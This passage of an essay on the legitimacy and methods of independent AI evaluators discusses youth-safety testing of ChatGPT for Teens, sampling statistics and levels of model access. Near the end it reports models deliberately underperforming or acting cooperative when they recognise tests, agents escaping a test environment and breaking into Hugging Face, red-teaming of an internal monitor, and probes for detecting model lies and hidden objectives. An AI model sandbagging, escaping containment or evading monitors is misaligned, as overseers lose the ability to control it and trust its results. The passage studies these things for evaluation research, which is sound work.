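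Taking part in an evaluation also doesn't guarantee a say in how it is run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which several countries' government institutes tested AI agents together. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, and its staff are credited as co-authors. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and there is no record of Kenya running the models.

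Buchanan and Keohane's standard applies to bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose rules affect people who can't vote on them. They look for three qualities: the institution must not persist in serious injustice, it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better, and it must have integrity, meaning that its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals. The more of these qualities it has, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. They reject the view that such a body must also be democratic, because no global electorate or shared public debate exists to make it so, and because its benefits are worth having in the meantime.

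Outsiders often can't check these qualities directly, so Buchanan and Keohane add a requirement easier to observe. The institution must release the information its critics need and be open to revising its goals and the terms of its accountability. If it persistently refuses, outsiders may presume that it is illegitimate.

The standard applies fairly well to evaluators. The Youth AI Safety Institute has a good claim to comparative benefit if nobody else is sending thousands of prompts from teenagers' accounts. Its integrity depends on whether it applies its 95% threshold for crisis disclosures as strictly to its funders' products as to anyone else's. Most evaluators can only publish, whereas the World Trade Organization can make disobedience expensive, so it seems fair to ask less of evaluators, at least until a law or a buyer makes their approval a condition of doing business.

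### The argument for testing without permission

These theories give an unelected evaluator something to aim at, but they don't yet explain why it may test a company's product uninvited. The argument for that has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Those who expose others to a risk owe them a justification that they can check.
2. Most of the people affected cannot check it themselves.
3. Companies and governments leave some harms unexamined.
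4. So others may test on their behalf, without the developer's consent.

A developer could reply to the premise about justification that its customers chose the product and that it answers to regulators and courts, not to everyone who has an opinion. Buchanan and Keohane themselves warn against "duty dumping", which is assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the resources to fulfill it. But the developer has this duty because it created the risk. Many of the people at risk also never chose the product. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* mentions a teacher who lost a job over an automated rating and a Black man whom police arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him. Even customers who did choose the product can't consent to a risk that the developer hasn't disclosed.

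Someone other than the developer must also be able to check the justification. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares AI companies that evaluate themselves to companies that audit their own accounts. Trade secrets may limit who can do the check, and perhaps what the checkers can publish, but an outside check is still necessary.

People can't adequately check AI systems for themselves, even though anyone can open a chatbot and try it. Millions of users complaining in public do find faults, perhaps more than a small team of testers would, but a parent who has one alarming conversation can't tell whether it was a fluke, and a rejected job applicant in New York can't calculate an impact ratio from one rejection. Publishing more data would not be enough either. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people can use information to hold an institution to account only if they can get it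 without unreasonable effort or expense and someone has put it together and interpreted it.

New laws and licensed evaluators are arriving quickly, which may be making the claim that companies and governments leave harms unexamined out of date. But Kalkar and colleagues find that American measures concentrate on the companies that build the most powerful models and on catastrophic risk. The Illinois audits address catastrophic risk, as does the FRONTIER AI Act, a July 2026 bill under which licensed evaluators would assess large developers every six months. Neither would do much to examine whether a chatbot encourages a 13-year-old to diet. Chowdhury's company sells evaluations of AI in particular settings and would gain from a broader approach, but anyone can check the finding against the bills.

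Governments sometimes withdraw from areas they once covered, which weakens the argument that gaps in official testing are a reason to improve the government rather than let private groups fill in. The British institute no longer covers bias, and the Trump administration stopped its own center from publishing assessments of models. Still, these gaps show only that someone should examine what official testing misses, and civil society has blind spots too, such as the labor behind AI models.

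The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. Nobody appointed these evaluators, and a group that declares itself the protector of teenagers may know little about testing. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2023) warns that without clear standards, claims that a product has been audited are hard to verify and may make bias and harm worse. A bad test can also frighten people away from a useful product.

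The reply depends on the conclusion being modest. A book reviewer needs no mandate from readers or permission from the author, and an evaluator who tests a public product and publishes the result is doing much the same thing. "On their behalf" here means for their benefit; whether a group can also speak for people is a separate question about representation. Requiring the developer's consent would defeat the purpose, because the developers with the most to hide would refuse. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders who are denied information to a used-car buyer whose seller won't let an independent mechanic inspect the car. A job applicant facing a hiring algorithm is often in a worse position, because they can't walk away as the buyer can.

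They also see an advantage in having many outside groups at work. Insiders know their institution best, but they can't know what scattered critics have found or predict when someone will combine those findings, and that uncertainty gives them a reason to behave well. Having several testers also offers some protection against a bad test, because another group can repeat it.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues' warning still applies when an evaluator does more than criticize. The argument supports a self-appointed group's right to test what is publicly available and publish its results and methods, but not a right to enter a company's offices or issue a safety certificate that the public must accept.

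### Four test cases

Evaluators rarely have every source of legitimacy at once. Four imaginary cases, each missing something important, show which of them matter most.

| Case | Input | Process | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous hobbyist makes a correct finding | None | Unknown | Good |
| A group with a million members runs a flawed test | Strong | Poor | Poor |
| A developer pays for a sound test | None | In doubt | Good |
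| An expert body has deep access but no constituency | None | Depends on what it can publish | Probably good |

An evaluator's legitimacy matters more when its findings are harder to check. Suppose an anonymous hobbyist posts a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to hide an eating disorder, and it works for anyone who tries it. The hobbyist's standing hardly matters, because the developer can confirm the fault in a minute and ought to fix it. Now suppose the hobbyist reports, also correctly, that the chatbot gives such advice in 12% of 2,000 conversations. Readers can't confirm that without repeating the work, and they can't ask an anonymous account how it chose the conversations or whether it left any out. A developer would have more excuse for ignoring this finding, although it is just as true.

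The million members can authorize their group to complain, but their support can't make an error rate correct. In the 2012 journal version of *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt argues that incompetent or biased practices cast doubt on input and output as well as on the process. That seems right here, since the members joined to protect their children, not to spread a mistake. The developer should reject the number but still take their worry seriously. In Black's terms, the group remains legitimate as a lobbyist. Whether it regains legitimacy as an evaluator depends largely on whether it publishes a correction, which would be evidence of the integrity that Buchanan and Keohane look for.

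The reader of this thought experiment knows that the paid test is sound, but the public would not. Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies control the terms of the evaluations they commission. Companies can also withhold the results, as some New York employers did. One good result therefore means little until people know how many other tests the developer paid for and whether the evaluator was free to publish a bad result. The developer can act on the finding with confidence, but others have little reason to heed the evaluator. A contract that guaranteed publication would give them a much stronger reason, though it would not remove every conflict of interest.

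The expert body resembles the British institute, or METR's staff inside Anthropic. Buchanan and Keohane would not require it to be elected, but they would want it to publish enough for other experts to dispute its conclusions. Its skill and access give it good standing on questions of fact, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, but no special standing to decide how much of that risk the public should accept. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that verification organizations should not decide for themselves which risks call for regulation. In practice, questions of fact are hard to separate from such decisions, because an expert body that chooses to test for weapons before bias has already judged which harms matter.

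### What users, courts and developers look for

In *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, Bernstein (2011) argues that standards of legitimacy come from the communities that have to accept an institution and from the norms of the wider society. An evaluator can therefore be legitimate to one audience but not another.

Most parents can't judge a sampling method, so they are likely to ask whether the tester is on their children's side and whether it understands how teenagers really use the product. These are Black's grounds of justice and democracy. A judge would care much more about procedure and expertise. American federal judges deciding whether to admit an expert's testimony consider whether others can test the method and how often it goes wrong. A large membership wouldn't help the expert, and the opposing lawyer could ask about any history of campaigning.

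Developers have more practical concerns. They want enough detail to reproduce a fault, and they usually want to be told about it before it is made public. Their acceptance of an evaluator is largely pragmatic in Suchman's sense, and it matters a great deal if the evaluator depends on them for access. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing findings are already threatening the independence of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place inside their companies.

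An organization that tries to satisfy one audience can lose the support of another. Black recounts how the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, had to give up its blacklists of non-compliant countries to get the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce those standards. ICANN, which manages internet domain names, repeatedly changed its membership and procedures to satisfy different critics and, according to one account that Black cites, ended up with little legitimacy in anyone's eyes.

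Black adds that an organization can ignore audiences it doesn't need. Common Sense Media can open a ChatGPT account without OpenAI's approval, but its ratings would be useless if parents stopped believing them. METR's staff could keep working without the public's attention, but they could not do the same work if Anthropic asked them to leave.

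## Technical capacity: what a small organization can measure with an ordinary account

Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens was a simulated-user test, in which researchers use a product while posing as a certain kind of user, such as a 13-year-old. The accounts cost little or nothing, so the main expense is people's time. The hard part is designing a test that produces meaningful numbers.

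### Designing the test

Testers start by choosing a harm and deciding what would count as a failure, preferably before they see any replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* set out the group's questions before the group had tested the new mode. Publishing questions early makes it harder for testers to search the results afterwards for anything that failed.

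Next they write the scenarios. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the full account of the October test, describes 390 different prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. Deciding in advance matters because a scorer who has just read a warm and sensible reply may be inclined to excuse a missing phone number.

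To test parental alerts, the team invented four teenagers, each with a backstory and instructions for how the conversation should deepen. Amara, 14, lives with an abusive father and asks for a plan to end her life. Priya, 13, hurts herself and keeps asking the same question in different disguises, once as a school project. Vivian, 17, has been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and wants support for cutting calories. Elise, 16, hides her purging from her family.

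The testers then opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, linked each one to a parent's account and left the settings unchanged. They ran conversations of under five minutes, 15, 30 and 45 minutes, and hour-long conversations for two of the characters. For the rest of the work, they used free and paid accounts for ages 13 to 17, with and without a linked parent, plus some adult accounts.

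Using real accounts also revealed problems the testers had not planned to look for. Deep into a conversation about hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT asked the supposed teenager which of two replies she preferred, to help improve the product. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it asked for an App Store rating. The testers also found that a teenager could get around Quiet Hours, the period when a parent has blocked the app, by changing the phone's time zone.

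### Scoring the replies

The Youth AI Safety Institute scored replies in two ways. Testers recorded whether each reply named a hotline, referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional, pointed to a general medical resource or encouraged talking to a trusted adult. A panel of four experts separately judged the quality of the replies, with at least three looking at each prompt.

Two people will rarely disagree about whether a reply contains a hotline. They may well disagree about whether it sounds too much like a friend, so a careful team has several people score the same replies and checks how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose that two scorers each call 10% of replies harmful. Even if they were choosing at random, they would agree on 82% of replies: 1% that both called harmful and 81% that both called harmless. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, therefore counts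 only the agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The institute discloses that it did not calculate agreement between its scorers. If they agreed on 91% of replies, and 82% agreement were expected by chance, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which is mediocre even though 91% sounds excellent. The missing calculation hardly affects the hotline counts, but it makes the judgments of quality less certain.

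Another AI model can score thousands of replies overnight, at lower cost than people, but Torney warns that it may share the tested system's blind spots. People should score a sample of the same replies, and the team should report how closely the model's scores match theirs.

### Recording versions and testing again

Every result needs a date and a description of the account. The captions on the institute's screenshots give the plan, the registered age, the settings and the day. The date matters because an announced feature may not be live yet. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on August 18, but they did not go live until September 10, so a test on September 5 could not have triggered them.

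The institute tested from July 13 to August 17 and again from August 25 to September 28, using the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. It acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, in which case the teen mode may not be responsible for every difference. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped separate the two effects, because a drop in hotline referrals on those accounts too would suggest that the model was the cause.

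### The five failures

#### Parental alerts

The new accounts produced no alerts. The older accounts produced four, two before the launch and two after. The first two came three hours and three days after the first crisis disclosure. The later two came within an hour of testing on those subjects, but neither gave the time of the conversation, which makes it hard for a parent to act on them.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the findings "inaccurate" because most of the testing may have finished before the links to parents became active, which takes about three hours. The institute checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer.

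It's unclear from this evidence why the alerts failed. The accounts that received alerts had weeks of sensitive conversation behind them, but their links to a parent were probably about as old, so either could explain the alerts. Only the new accounts with links older than three hours can help distinguish the two explanations. If there were four of these, an alert that works half the time would still fail on all four about 6% of the time. An easy way to improve the test would be to link the accounts a day before starting. Until then, OpenAI's objection is serious, though parents had little way of knowing about the three-hour wait, which OpenAI added to its help pages only after the institute had shown it a draft of the findings.

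#### Crisis referrals

After the launch, 74% of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 crisis prompts offered a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource, down from 77%. ChatGPT fell below the 95% threshold on three severe harms: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania, which the institute counts as one harm. Hotline referrals fell overall, but the change varied widely by topic.

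| Subject of the prompt | Replies naming a hotline, before launch | After launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |

Other changes were mixed. The institute's clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound and some of it better than in July. Replies were about half as long, but their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a crisis prompt contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder that the experts thought needed none, and teenagers who see hotlines too often may stop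 reading them.

OpenAI told Fried (*Not safe for kids*, 2026) that its larger-scale data showed more hotlines appearing to users under 18 over the same period. Both findings could be true, because the total number of hotlines shown can rise while the share of crisis messages that get one falls. The total could rise if OpenAI identified more teenagers or if more of them sent such messages. OpenAI may also be counting banners that appear outside the reply. Outsiders can't check these explanations without OpenAI's figures.

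#### Talking like a friend

The testers sent ChatGPT 168 prompts about relationships and growing up from accounts with user ages of 13 and 17, before and after the launch. Most replies were functionally the same in both periods, although OpenAI had promised that the chatbot would not suggest it has feelings. Asked for its favorite color, ChatGPT answered "Probably deep blue" with a heart. It turned down a teenager with a crush on it but offered to keep chatting "in a friendly way". The institute relies on examples rather than a failure rate, and people will disagree about how harmful it is for a chatbot to claim a favorite color. ChatGPT's advice about telling an adult is stronger evidence. It reliably suggested this when a stranger or a brother was the possible danger, but rarely when the worry was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

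#### Study mode

When a teenager asked for help with an assignment, a new pop-up included the option "Show me the answer" in 43% of replies on the 13-year-old's account and 90% on the 17-year-old's. With Study mode off, ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% before the launch, though it usually reminded the student about Study mode first. OpenAI confirmed to Fried that, after consulting teenagers and education experts, it designed Study mode so that students can leave it during the hours a parent sets. The two sides therefore agree about how the product behaves, and more testing can't resolve their disagreement about how it should behave.

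#### Age detection

OpenAI says it needs several kinds of evidence to identify a teenager on an adult account, which can take up to two weeks. The test lasted only a week, which was too short to show that the system fails, but it did show that a 13-year-old can go a week without the full teen protections. OpenAI says that users get some extra protection in the meantime, but the testers saw no change.

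### How sure a percentage is

Small organizations often report one striking percentage, which may be much less certain than the number of replies suggests. In a hypothetical test, a group writes 60 prompts, sends each one 20 times and judges 40% of the 1,200 replies harmful. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 2025 test of ChatGPT used the same design.

If the 1,200 replies were independent of each other, the usual 95% margin of error would be

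1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,200) = 0.028

or about 2.8 percentage points either way. But replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. A prompt that gets a dangerous diet plan once will probably get one again, so the twentieth reply adds less information than a reply to a new prompt would.

The within-prompt correlation measures this resemblance. It is 0 if repeated replies are no more alike than replies to different prompts, and 1 if every repeat gets the same verdict. Suppose it is 0.5. The design effect, the factor by which the resemblance reduces the useful size of the sample, is then

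1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5

The 1,200 replies give only as much information as about 114 independent ones (1,200 / 10.5). Putting 114 into the first formula gives a margin of error of about 9 points. The group can say that the failure rate is between 31% and 49%, but it cannot tell 40% from 45%.

More repetition barely helps, but more prompts do.

| Invented design | Replies | Worth, in independent replies | Margin of error |
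|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 prompts, 20 times each | 1,200 | 114 | 9.0 points |
| 60 prompts, 100 times each | 6,000 | 119 | 8.8 points |
| 600 prompts, twice each | 1,200 | 800 | 3.4 points |

A small group should therefore put most of its effort into writing varied prompts. Repeats are still useful for finding out whether a prompt fails always or only occasionally. The margin also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what users might write, but testers usually choose prompts they expect to be revealing, and the formula doesn't correct for that.

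A rough version of this calculation gives the 10-point fall in hotline referrals in the ChatGPT test a margin of error of about 9 points, if testers scored each of the 201 crisis prompts once in each period and the replies were independent. The fall is probably real but could be quite small. The 3-point fall in replies offering any resource could easily be chance. Comparing the same prompts in both periods should narrow these margins, while similar prompts failing together would widen them. The 60-point fall on depression is too large to be chance unless there were only a handful of such prompts. The finding that ChatGPT missed about a quarter of the crises doesn't depend on a comparison with July, so it is better supported than the claim that the teen mode made things worse.

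### How often the harm happens

The 40% failure rate in the invented test can't be applied to all conversations, because the testers brought up the dangerous subject every time and ordinary users don't. If one real conversation in 2,000 raises it, and the prompts are typical of those conversations, the harm occurs in one conversation in 5,000 (0.4 × 1/2,000).

A hypothetical rate of one harmful conversation in 5,000 can still mean many harmful conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them had only one conversation a week, that rate would produce more than 200,000 harmful conversations weekly.

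The average also doesn't show who gets hurt. A teenager with an eating disorder may bring up dieting nearly every day, and for her 40% is the more relevant number. A subject can also come up in a small share of conversations but involve many people. *Child AI Safety* (Mock and Parham, 2026) cites a RAND finding that nearly one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice. This could be true even if such conversations are rare compared with those about homework and video games.

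A tester can't determine the one-in-2,000 figure with any number of test accounts, because it depends on what real users write, which a tester, unlike the developer, can't see. The institute has asked OpenAI to share data and the results of its internal assessments.

Common Sense Media's ratings partly avoid the problem. They combine a harm's severity with its likelihood, but a severe harm counts as high risk even when it is unlikely, and as unacceptable when it is any more likely than that. The rating for the worst harms therefore depends very little on likelihood, which the testers can't measure. This is defensible when a missed crisis can be fatal, as long as parents don't take "unacceptable" to mean "common".

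### Transluce's automated evaluation

In August 2026 the technical nonprofit Transluce published a much larger test of how AI models respond to people in mental distress. In it, 157 computer-generated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from eight developers, and automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviors. Each user had an average of about four conversations with each version, so the test emphasized variety over repetition. A team of people typing into ordinary accounts could not do this in a few weeks.

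Simulated users may not resemble real ones. To help Transluce make its simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and sent it anonymized patterns, which it used, but not the conversations themselves, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviors, and people labeled some conversations to check the automated judges. Transluce also published the transcripts and the judges' results, so others can look for mistakes.

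Transluce found that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older models such as GPT-4o. The newer models still helped with some dangerous tasks, such as a farewell note, when a user presented them as practical work.

Axios reports that a model may recommend getting help and write the note in the same reply. A scorer who only looks for a hotline would count that reply as a success. The institute's expert panel might have caught the problem, but its headline referral figures would not show it.

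Transluce reported progress and the institute reported decline, but they compared different things. Transluce compared recent models with those from a year or two earlier, and the newest model it tested came out in July 2026, before ChatGPT for Teens. The institute compared one product with itself over a few weeks. The two evaluations agree on the most dangerous behavior, since the institute also found that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm.

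Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by Mpathic, a Seattle organization, in which six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled with subtle signs and long conversations. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

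Transluce used its special access to check whether results from API tests also hold for the apps people use. It found that, apart from banners with crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the consumer app than through the API. This is reassuring for groups that can run only API tests, at least on these subjects, but the finding doesn't cover features such as parental alerts. Transluce could not make the comparison for older models such as GPT-4o because developers no longer offer them in their apps.

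It plans to release its tools by the end of 2026, so smaller groups may soon be able to use its method. These groups would still have to pay for the computing and find the clinicians.

### Who has the skills

Testing a chatbot for teenagers well requires knowledge of teenagers, medicine, statistics and how to run the software, and few organizations have staff who cover all four.

Advocacy groups for children usually know what worries parents and how teenagers write, including slang that Torney says testers have to keep up with. They often rely on outside partners for medical expertise. For an earlier assessment of four chatbots, Common Sense Media (2025) worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab, and psychiatrists decided which prompts in the October test needed a crisis resource. They seem weaker in statistics, judging by the missing agreement figures. The institute has begun working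 with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to find out which test methods are sound.

Technical nonprofits such as Transluce have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They can simulate thousands of users, but they may not know that a fluttering heartbeat after purging is a sign of physical danger, and so may be unable to judge a model's response to it. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) warns that automated scores without clinical anchors may overstate progress, so Transluce had good reason to recruit its 30 experts. Commercial evaluators are also bringing in outside experts. Mock and Parham announced in August that their testing company, Vals, was developing youth tests with clinicians and academic researchers.

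Universities are perhaps the best placed because they have statisticians and medical schools on the same campus, but they tend to publish slowly, and the products change every week. Government institutes have strong engineers, but expertise in anthrax doesn't help much with questions about a 13-year-old's diet. Developers can buy expertise. OpenAI, for example, built its own mental health benchmark with more than 80 licensed experts. The benchmark covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, which OpenAI says most tests have focused on.

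Language is a gap for nearly all of them. The institute ran its whole test from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area. A safeguard that detects an American teenager's hints about self-harm may miss the same hints in Kiswahili, and a translated prompt may not sound like a Kenyan teenager. A local youth group with no programmers could write better prompts than a large technical team and test them with a few phones and a spreadsheet.

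## What each level of model access lets an evaluator find out

The Youth AI Safety Institute could show that ChatGPT's parental alerts failed on new accounts, but finding out why would have required access to OpenAI's systems. The table shows what an evaluator could find out about one harm, a chatbot helping a teenager hide an eating disorder, at each of five levels of access.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
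|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Can a 13-year-old get this help from the app? | How many 13-year-olds have done so? |
| Programming interface (API) | How often does the model give such help across thousands of test prompts? | Do the app's parental alerts work? |
| Output probabilities | How close did the model come to giving a different answer? | Did it behave well because it recognized a test? |
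| Model internals | Could the model still give the help it refuses to give? | Does the company act on its own warnings? |
| Company documents, logs and staff | How often do real users ask, and what does the company do about it? | What happened to a teenager after she closed the app? |

An account and an API both provide black-box access, but developers sometimes give invited evaluators a special API before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that this API may offer a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or let evaluators switch off the safety filters. Comparing results with and without the filters shows how much protection they add. Evaluators who have only the public product can't make that comparison, and message limits may leave them with too few replies to calculate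 reliable percentages.

What an evaluator can find out also depends on how long it has access. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the British government's institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, an evaluator can run tests it already has, but it has little time to write new ones or work out why a test gave a strange result.

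### Probabilities behind the answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Users normally see only the chosen token.

Suppose a group asks a model whether to interview a job applicant, yes or no, and changes only the name on the résumé. The model gives "yes" a probability of 52% with one name and 48% with the other. A tester who sees only the answers would need about 1,200 replies for each name before the margin of error on the difference shrank to the size of the difference itself:

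1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,200) = 0.04

A tester who can see the model's probabilities needs only one reply for each name. With or without them, a tester would still have to try many résumés, since a gap between names on one résumé could be a quirk of that résumé.

Charnock and colleagues call this grey-box access because it reveals a little of what happens inside the model. Companies have reason to be careful with it, since outsiders can use the probabilities to work out trade secrets such as a model's size.

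### Inside the model

A model's internals include its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. An evaluator who can adjust the weights can retrain the model slightly and see whether it starts giving instructions it used to refuse to give. If it does, the model already had the ability to give them, even though it refused.

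In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs will miss some failures. White-box access to the model's inner workings would let evaluators attack it more effectively, retrain it and study how it reaches its answers. Casper and colleagues also called for access to documentation, training data and the results of internal tests, so that evaluators would know where to look for problems.

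*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an exercise in which teams of auditors examined a language model for a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, while the team with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the weights alone may not explain its success.

A newer argument for white-box access is that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, or act more cooperative than they otherwise would. Apollo Research (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need to look inside the model, because its answers may not be representative. Realistic user accounts may also offer some protection, since a long, rambling chat with a supposed 13-year-old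 probably looks less like a test than a list of standard questions does.

### Inside the company

Some risks arise before there is a product to test. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, since the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator and would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but the timing of the incident still supports it.

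Much also depends on how a company uses its models. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators inside a company examine how it monitors its own agents, what it permits them to do and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their developers intended. METR did some of this work in October 2026, when one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several new weaknesses that nobody could have found with only a ChatGPT account.

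Access to a company doesn't necessarily include access to its models. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident, but Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, point out that the debate over access neglects two other things an auditor could ask for: more data and more computing power. They trained a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do an auditor's job. They then varied three resources:

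- access, from the model's final answer alone to the activations in its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output)
- data, meaning the number of queries or recorded conversations
- computing power, meaning the size of the probe

The experiment tested a grid of combinations of model access and data, running each one 64 times. If a lot of access with little data gives the same result as little access with a lot of data, an auditor can trade one for the other.

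The fairness task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring model gives men an average score of 0.50 and women 0.35, the gap is 0.15. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, pushing some toward large gaps and others toward small ones. The probe had 4 to 100 queries for each estimate.

In the manipulation task, an auditor sends in one application, but a dishonest developer secretly runs a similar one that gets the opposite decision and reports that result instead. The probe had to tell honest answers from swapped ones across 1,500 small classifiers.

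For the lie-detection task, the team used conversations with four large language models, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Each model had judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and misjudged a statement that it judged correctly without them. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

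The team measured success on the manipulation and lie-detection tasks by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task and measure | More data | Larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
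| Manipulated answers (AUROC) | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped beyond the smallest probes | Rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies (AUROC) | Rose by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Rose by at most 0.035 | Rose by 0.13 with one hidden layer, at most 0.01 for each further layer |

Access added little to the estimates of the fairness gap because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who collects enough outputs can already estimate the gap.

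When answers were manipulated, a probe that received only a yes or no did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had, because the swapped answer was also plausible. Seeing the model's raw score helped, as did seeing the hidden layers closest to the output and to the input. Even with this access, the average of about 0.69 is far from reliable, though it includes probes with very little data.

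This result is more of a concern for invited auditors than for advocacy groups, because a developer can swap answers for an auditor only if it knows who is asking. Common Sense Media's testers used accounts that looked like any other teenager's, so OpenAI would have had to identify them before it could swap their answers.

The lie-detection results come closest to showing how much extra data it takes to replace model access. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 conversations and one hidden layer. Thirty times as much data therefore almost made up for the missing access. With both the 3,000 conversations and the hidden layer, the probe scored 0.98. The trade-off varied by model, and on Mistral's the extra data could make up the whole difference.

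The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new kinds, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. On those lies, the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models scored 0.49 and 0.47, about the same as guessing. More training data usually made performance on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probe had learned the peculiarities of the old ones. These results are a reason to doubt that white-box access will soon solve the problem of models that recognize tests, since a model could mislead evaluators in a way no one has trained a probe to detect.

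### From small classifiers to deployed products

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 parameters each. The largest probes were more than 200 times the size of the models they were used to audit. No outside evaluator will audit ChatGPT with a network 200 times its size, so the study's figures for computing power have limited relevance to commercial chatbots.

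The researchers also trained the fairness probe on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had already measured, whereas the auditor of a hiring tool usually has one model and doesn't know its gap. Goyal and colleagues say their method is for researchers in controlled settings and that their curves don't represent every kind of audit.

The reasoning about fairness should apply to larger models better than the numbers do, because a gap in outputs is visible whether the model has 900 parameters or 70 billion. But every auditor in the experiment could at least send queries and get answers. The Cornell students who studied New York's hiring law couldn't do even that, because employers don't let strangers run applications through their software. Basic black-box access would have helped them more than any amount of computing power.

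The lie-detection task used models with up to 72 billion parameters, so it is more relevant to real chatbots. But the lies came from a research dataset, and the probe was applied to a model on its own rather than to a product.

Casper and colleagues' position holds only for some kinds of audit. Black-box access is not enough to detect a dishonest developer, and probably not enough to find a model's hidden abilities. But it can be enough to measure unequal treatment if the auditor can ask the model many questions.

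### Four levels of assurance

Evaluators also need a way to tell readers how much confidence their level of access justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

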